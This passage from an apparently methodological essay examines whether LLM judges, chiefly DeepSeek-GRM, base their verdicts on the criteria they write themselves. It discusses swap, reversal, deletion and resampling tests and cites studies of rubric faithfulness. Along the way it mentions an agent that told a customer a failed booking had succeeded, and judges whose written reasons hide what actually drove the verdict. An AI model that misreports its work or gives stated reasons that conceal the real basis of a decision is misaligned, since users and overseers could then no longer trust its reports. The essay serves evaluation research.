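In the cryptocurrency case described earlier, the credits in the critique favour response 2 by 65 points to 55, but the judge gave response 1 a 7 and response 2 a 5. Partial credit might explain the order. Response 1 fell short on criteria worth 45 points (accurate prices and an updated table), and response 2 on criteria worth 35 (guidance and clarity). If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of those points that the judge awarded anyway, the totals are

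$$T_1 = 55 + 45a, \qquad T_2 = 65 + 35b$$

and response 1 leads only if $45a - 35b > 10$. If response 2 gets no partial credit, response 1 needs just over 22% of the points it missed. If both get the same share, response 1 can never lead, because $a$ would have to exceed 1. The critique describes response 1 as lacking on its weak criteria and response 2 as scoring poorly on its own, which fixes neither $a$ nor $b$. The same text is therefore compatible with either order. It doesn't readily explain the 5, since response 2 has at least 65 points. To get there, the judge must have marked response 2 down on criteria it had met, or used the prompt's unweighted standing criteria.

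The critique also contains factual errors. It credits response 1 with a warning about investment risk that the printed response doesn't contain, so response 1's total should be 45. If response 2 made up its prices, as seems likely, it gets no points for accurate prices or for putting them in a table, and its total drops to 20. With both corrections, the judge's criteria favour response 1, as the verdict did, so the verdict conflicts with the critique but not necessarily with the criteria.

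The second case is a programming question about a number sequence called Tribonacci in the prompt. Response 2 is correct, and response 1 has an extra term in its formula for odd positions. The paper prints three samples of the judge's output. The judge saw the responses in reverse order in samples 2 and 3, but the table uses the original numbering throughout.

| Sample | Weight on correctness | Judge's finding | Response 1 | Response 2 |
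|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Both programs have a mistake | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 40% | Only response 1 has a mistake | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 40% | Only response 1 has a mistake | 7 | 10 |

The tie in sample 1 occurs because the model misreads a correct program, not because it applies a different standard. In samples 2 and 3, the model uses the same four criteria with the same weights and finds the same mistake, but it gives the faulty program a 5 in one and a 7 in the other.

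Samples 1 and 3 also list partial scores, but under the prompt's four standing headings instead of the criteria the judge had just written. In sample 1 these average 8 for both programs, which is also the final score for each. In sample 3 they average 7.5 and 9.75, and the final scores are 7 and 10. So where the judge showed its working, it used the fixed list. Its own correctness criterion may still have influenced the scores indirectly, since in sample 3 the faulty program got 6 for usefulness and the correct one got 10.

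In the remaining case, a student wants a neuroscience review with metaphors. The critique describes both responses as comprehensive and clear, but it rates the metaphors in response 2 as better and calls that response highly engaging. The judge scores them 8 and 9. This order agrees with the criteria, but almost any weights would produce it, because the critique never rates response 2 as clearly worse. The same is true of samples 2 and 3 of the programming question. Only the cryptocurrency output has criteria that favor different responses, and its verdict went against the strengths the critique had credited. One output can't show how often this happens.

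Liu and colleagues read ten of DeepSeek-GRM's wrong verdicts from each benchmark. They mostly blamed the critiques, because the judge struggles with complex responses, tasks such as counting and pattern matching, and questions that need expert knowledge. They found that the principles were correct in most cases but that the weights sometimes caused a wrong result. They also disagreed with some of the benchmark labels. Elsewhere they acknowledged that the judge can fail to follow principles that involve calculation, and suggested giving it tools such as a code interpreter.

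This reading is plausible, but the sample contains only wrong verdicts, so it cannot show how often the judge picked the right answer while ignoring its principles. Attributing the errors to the weights is also a causal claim, and testing it would require changing the weights and rerunning the judge.

### Recomputing the score from the stated weights

A second model and a program can do the sums above on thousands of outputs. The model reads each critique and records how far each answer meets each criterion, and the program applies the weights and compares the resulting order with the verdict. The test is useful only on outputs where each answer does better on at least one criterion, since in the others almost any weights give the same winner. Systems that score each criterion separately and add up the credits in code pass this test by design.

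If the verdict often contradicts the order recomputed from the stated weights and credits, those weights and credits did not determine the verdict. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they did, because leaked criteria also agree with the verdict.

Agreement doesn't show that the criteria are good either. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a rubric and then answer a prompt, much as a self-writing judge writes a rubric and then gives a verdict. They rewarded one version mainly for answers that satisfied its own rubric, and also for writing about ten criteria, to discourage trivial rubrics. A separate judge was 71.3% accurate on RewardBench 2 with rubrics from the untrained model, 68.1% with rubrics from this version, and 74.6% with rubrics from a version rewarded for satisfying reference rubrics.

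The self-consistent model did get better at following instructions during this training, with its average score rising from 53.2 to 57.2. Learning to keep to its rubrics improved its answers, but the rubrics became less useful to a judge.

A consistent output can also hide an influence that the judge never mentions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests for this by labeling two answers, for instance one as written by a human and the other by a language model, and then swapping the labels. It measures how often the verdict changes and how often the judge's written reason mentions the label. If the verdict follows the label while the reasons discuss only clarity and accuracy, the stated criteria are not the only cause of the verdict, even if the scores add up correctly.

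### Swapping in another prompt's criteria

To learn whether criteria cause a verdict, researchers have to change only the criteria. With a judge like DeepSeek-GRM, they can stop the output after the criteria, replace the list with one the judge wrote for an unrelated prompt, and let the judge continue with the critique and scores. This keeps the format the judge learned in training.

For the blue-sky question, the new list might come from a request for a travel plan, with criteria such as a realistic budget and short journeys between sights. Neither answer meets these criteria, so a judge that relied on them should give both answers similar scores, while a judge that ignored them would give 8 and 3 again.

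If replacing the generated criteria with an absurd list changes the scores, the list affects them, but perhaps only because it confuses the judge. If the scores don't change, the judge may still be using other criteria, such as its own usual standards or the standing criteria in the prompt. A fuller experiment would therefore repeat the swap with the standing criteria removed.

A milder swap replaces the judge's list with one it wrote for the same question on another run. This list fits the question, so it is unlikely to confuse the judge, but the two lists may be almost identical, as in samples 2 and 3 of the programming case. Kawabata and Sugawara came close to this test when they compared high- and low-quality rubrics for the same pair and found large differences in accuracy. But they placed the rubrics in the judge's input, and a judge may respond differently to a rubric it receives than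 to one it has just written.

### Deleting, reversing and paraphrasing criteria

Smaller edits can show which criterion matters. The simplest is to delete one criterion, which works best when the same criteria apply to every case, as in RubricForge, a system introduced in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, August 2026). Its judge decides whether an AI agent completed a task, such as changing a customer's flight booking. A language model revises a general rubric using runs the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. The researchers then freeze the best version and use it on new runs. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model acts as agent and judge.

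Quinn and colleagues deleted each of the frozen rubric's five criteria in turn and tested the judge on 62 test runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. With all five criteria, the judge passed 6 of the 52 failed runs. It passed 7 without the criterion on fulfilling the customer's request and 5 without the one on tool use. Deleting any of the other three left the totals unchanged.

These changes are tiny, so the experiment gives little evidence about which criterion matters most. A criterion may also seem unimportant only because another one measures much the same thing. In that case, deleting both might have a large effect even though deleting either one alone has none.

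Quinn and colleagues emphasise that the judge can trace each verdict to a named criterion. Deleting that criterion tests whether the verdict depended on it. In one run, the booking system rejected a payment because the amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge correctly failed the run but named "Successful Authentication", which concerns the customer's identity, as the main criterion violated. Deleting this criterion changed none of the totals, so the verdict probably didn't depend on it.

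Replacing the entire rubric also changed little. Switching from the original general rubric to the RubricForge version changed the judge's verdict on only three of the 62 runs, all failures that the judge had passed under the general rubric. False passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

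Reversing a criterion is a stronger test because we can predict which way the verdict should change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried this on criteria from HealthBench. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge decided whether a medical answer met a single criterion. Mistral-7B then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge assessed the same answer again. In a companion experiment, the criterion stayed the same, and Mistral wrote one answer that was meant to satisfy it and another that was meant to violate it. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria and the paired answers by hand. The figures are percentages of pairs.

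| What changed | Verdict changed as expected | "Met" both times | "Not met" both times | Verdict changed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion, with answers by Gemma | 16.8 | 0.8 | 82.4 | – |
| The criterion, with answers by Llama | 32.2 | 3.1 | 64.7 | – |
| The answer | 37.7 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 17.8 |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge often fails to track either the criterion or the answer. The last row supports this conclusion, because random guessing would put 25% in each column and the judge did only moderately better. But the row also suggests that the judge is weak in general, so its failure to respond to reversed criteria may not be strong evidence about better judges.

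The first two rows have another explanation. Nearly all their unchanged verdicts are "not met" both times, which can be correct. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend a certain drug and the reversed one requires it to advise against that drug, an answer that never mentions the drug meets neither. The reversal test is unambiguous only when every answer must meet exactly one of the two versions, as with "has at most 100 words" and "has more than 100 words".

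When a test reverses a criterion for a judge that compares two answers, the reversed criterion should also be something a reasonable person could want. If "correct explanation" became "incorrect explanation", the judge might be right not to follow it. Replacing "short enough to hold a child's attention" with "as detailed as possible" would test whether the judge follows its criteria without requiring it to reward a false answer.

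Bagaria and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the same judge's decisions from the criterion alone, without the question or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for a classifier that always gives the same label. The criteria that the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and used words such as "not" and "fails" more often. The judge's decisions may depend on this wording, but some criteria are also harder to meet than others, and a classifier could learn to spot them even if the judge based every decision on the answer.

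*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) divides the causes of a judge's strictness into the rubric's content, its layout, the rule for combining credits and the choice of judge model, and finds that content matters most. It measures each factor's contribution with Shapley values, which average that contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. When factors overlap, this works better than deleting one at a time.

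The paper also argues that accuracy hides the effect. For example, a strict judge might pass 30 of 50 good answers and no bad ones, while a lenient judge passes all 50 good answers and 20 of 50 bad ones. Both are 80% accurate despite their different standards. This result is compatible with the reversal experiment, since changing a rubric's content can make a judge stricter overall without making it apply each criterion correctly. In both papers, the judge received its criteria from someone else.

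Paraphrasing is a control for all of these edits, because rewording a criterion without changing its meaning shouldn't change the verdict. If paraphrases change as many verdicts as reversals do, the judge is responding to the wording rather than the meaning.

### Comparing with plain resampling

A judge that samples its text at random will sometimes change its verdict on the same input, so any edit will seem to have an effect unless researchers also count the verdicts that change on a plain rerun. In a diagnostic on UltraFeedback, *PReMISE* (2026) found that about 60% of the cases a judge had got wrong came out right on repeated sampling, with no change to the rubric. A useless rubric edit tested on only those wrong cases would have appeared to fix many of them. Bagaria and colleagues report no rerun baseline for their reversals.

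Suppose that researchers test a judge on 1,000 pairs. When they rerun it with its own criteria, 8% of the verdicts flip, and when they swap in another prompt's criteria, 9% do. Treating the two rates as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. The observed excess of 1 point is smaller than its standard error, so the experiment shows no effect. It doesn't prove that there is none, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +3.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, the researchers would need about 12,000 pairs.

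Both conditions use the same pairs, so a paired analysis is better. Suppose 60 pairs flip in both conditions, 30 only after the swap and 20 only on the rerun. The 60 don't affect the difference between the conditions, so the test compares only the 30 with the 20. That split could be chance, since a fair coin would produce one at least this uneven about 20% of the time.

Flip rates have a less obvious flaw. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer A with its own criteria, and $q'$ the probability after a swap. Two ordinary runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, and an ordinary run disagrees with a swapped one with probability $q(1-q') + q'(1-q)$. The difference is

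$$\text{excess flips} = (q' - q)(1 - 2q)$$

If the judge is undecided ($q = 0.5$), the excess is always zero, even if the new criteria make the judge choose A every time. If $q = 0.8$ and a new list lowers it to 0.4, the excess is 24 points. If another list raises it to 0.95, the excess is −9 points. These effects can cancel when averaged over many pairs, so a judge that responds strongly to its criteria could show no excess.

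Researchers can run each condition several times per pair and compare how often the judge picks A. The probability shift that Kawabata and Sugawara measured gives similar information in one step. For DeepSeek-GRM, researchers could also compare the gap between the two scores, which would shrink if the scores changed from 8 and 3 to 7 and 5, even though the winner stayed the same.

Resampling can also be an experiment in its own right. Researchers could have the judge write several lists of criteria for one pair and complete each list several times. If $D$ is the gap between the scores and $P$ the list, the total variation splits into two parts:

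$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid P)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[D \mid P]\right)$$

The first part is the variation among judgments that share a list, such as samples 2 and 3 of the programming question, where the gaps were 4 and 3. The second is the variation between lists, which is zero if the choice of list makes no difference. This test needs no unnatural edits, but it can miss an influence if the judge always writes nearly the same list, and it doesn't distinguish a leaked criterion from any other influence.

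### Predicting the verdict before the criteria exist

The last test checks whether the verdict is already fixed before the judge starts to write. The simplest version compares the scores the judge gives immediately with those it gives after writing criteria and a critique. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on judges that explain their choices after the fact, describes related measures from research on reasoning models. One is early answering, in which researchers cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. Another tracks the model's confidence in its final answer as the reasoning unfolds.

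The baseline is again the agreement between resampled judgments. If two full judgments agree on 92% of pairs and an immediate verdict agrees with a full one on 91%, what the judge writes before its verdict hardly affects which answer wins. In the RM-R1 paper, a separately trained judge that wrote no reasoning did almost as well as RM-R1 on RewardBench but much worse on RMB, so the result may well depend on the benchmark.

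Forcing an immediate answer puts the judge in a situation it wasn't trained for. An alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the verdict from the judge's internal activations before it has written anything. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) applied probes and direct edits of the activations to 41 judges. Edits first flipped the verdict a median of 58% of the way through the network's layers, earlier than the layers where the verdict could first be detected. These measurements cover the layers that produce a single token, so they can't show whether the verdict came before the criteria. Testing that would require applying the same tools at the end of the prompt and again after the criteria.

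A perfectly predictable verdict could still depend on the criteria. A judge might always write "correct explanation" for science questions and then choose the correct answer because of that criterion. An observer could predict both steps, but removing the criterion would change the verdict. An unpredictable verdict, however, might depend on chance wording in the critique rather than on the criteria.

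Prediction is most useful alongside the swap test. If the verdict is predictable and swapping the criteria doesn't change it, the criteria probably just comment on a decision the judge had already made. If the verdict is predictable but the swap does change it, the criteria may be a real step in a regular process, or they may carry the judge's first impression into the critique, as leaked criteria do. Replacing them with criteria written from the question alone helps distinguish these cases. If the judge still reaches the same verdict, the verdict didn't depend on the leak.

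### Experiments on DeepSeek-GRM

There appears to be no published experiment that swaps, reverses or deletes individual principles within DeepSeek-GRM's own output. Liu and colleagues came closest when they gave the judge GPT-4o's filtered principles, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points on each of two test sets. On Chat Hard, this drop is a net loss of about six pairs out of 456, and its standard error is about 2.8 points if the two accuracies are treated as independent. They report only the accuracies, so it is unclear how many verdicts changed in each direction or would have changed on a rerun.

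Replacing the principles with an equally long list from another prompt would also separate the effect of their content from the effect of the extra text. Comparing the judge with one that has no principles cannot separate these effects.

The experiment would take a modest amount of compute. It would need 32,000 judgments, from 1,000 pairs with eight runs per pair in each of four conditions (the judge's own criteria, swapped, reversed and paraphrased). DeepSeek's team generated about three times as many, roughly 95,500, to test 32-vote scoring on RewardBench alone.
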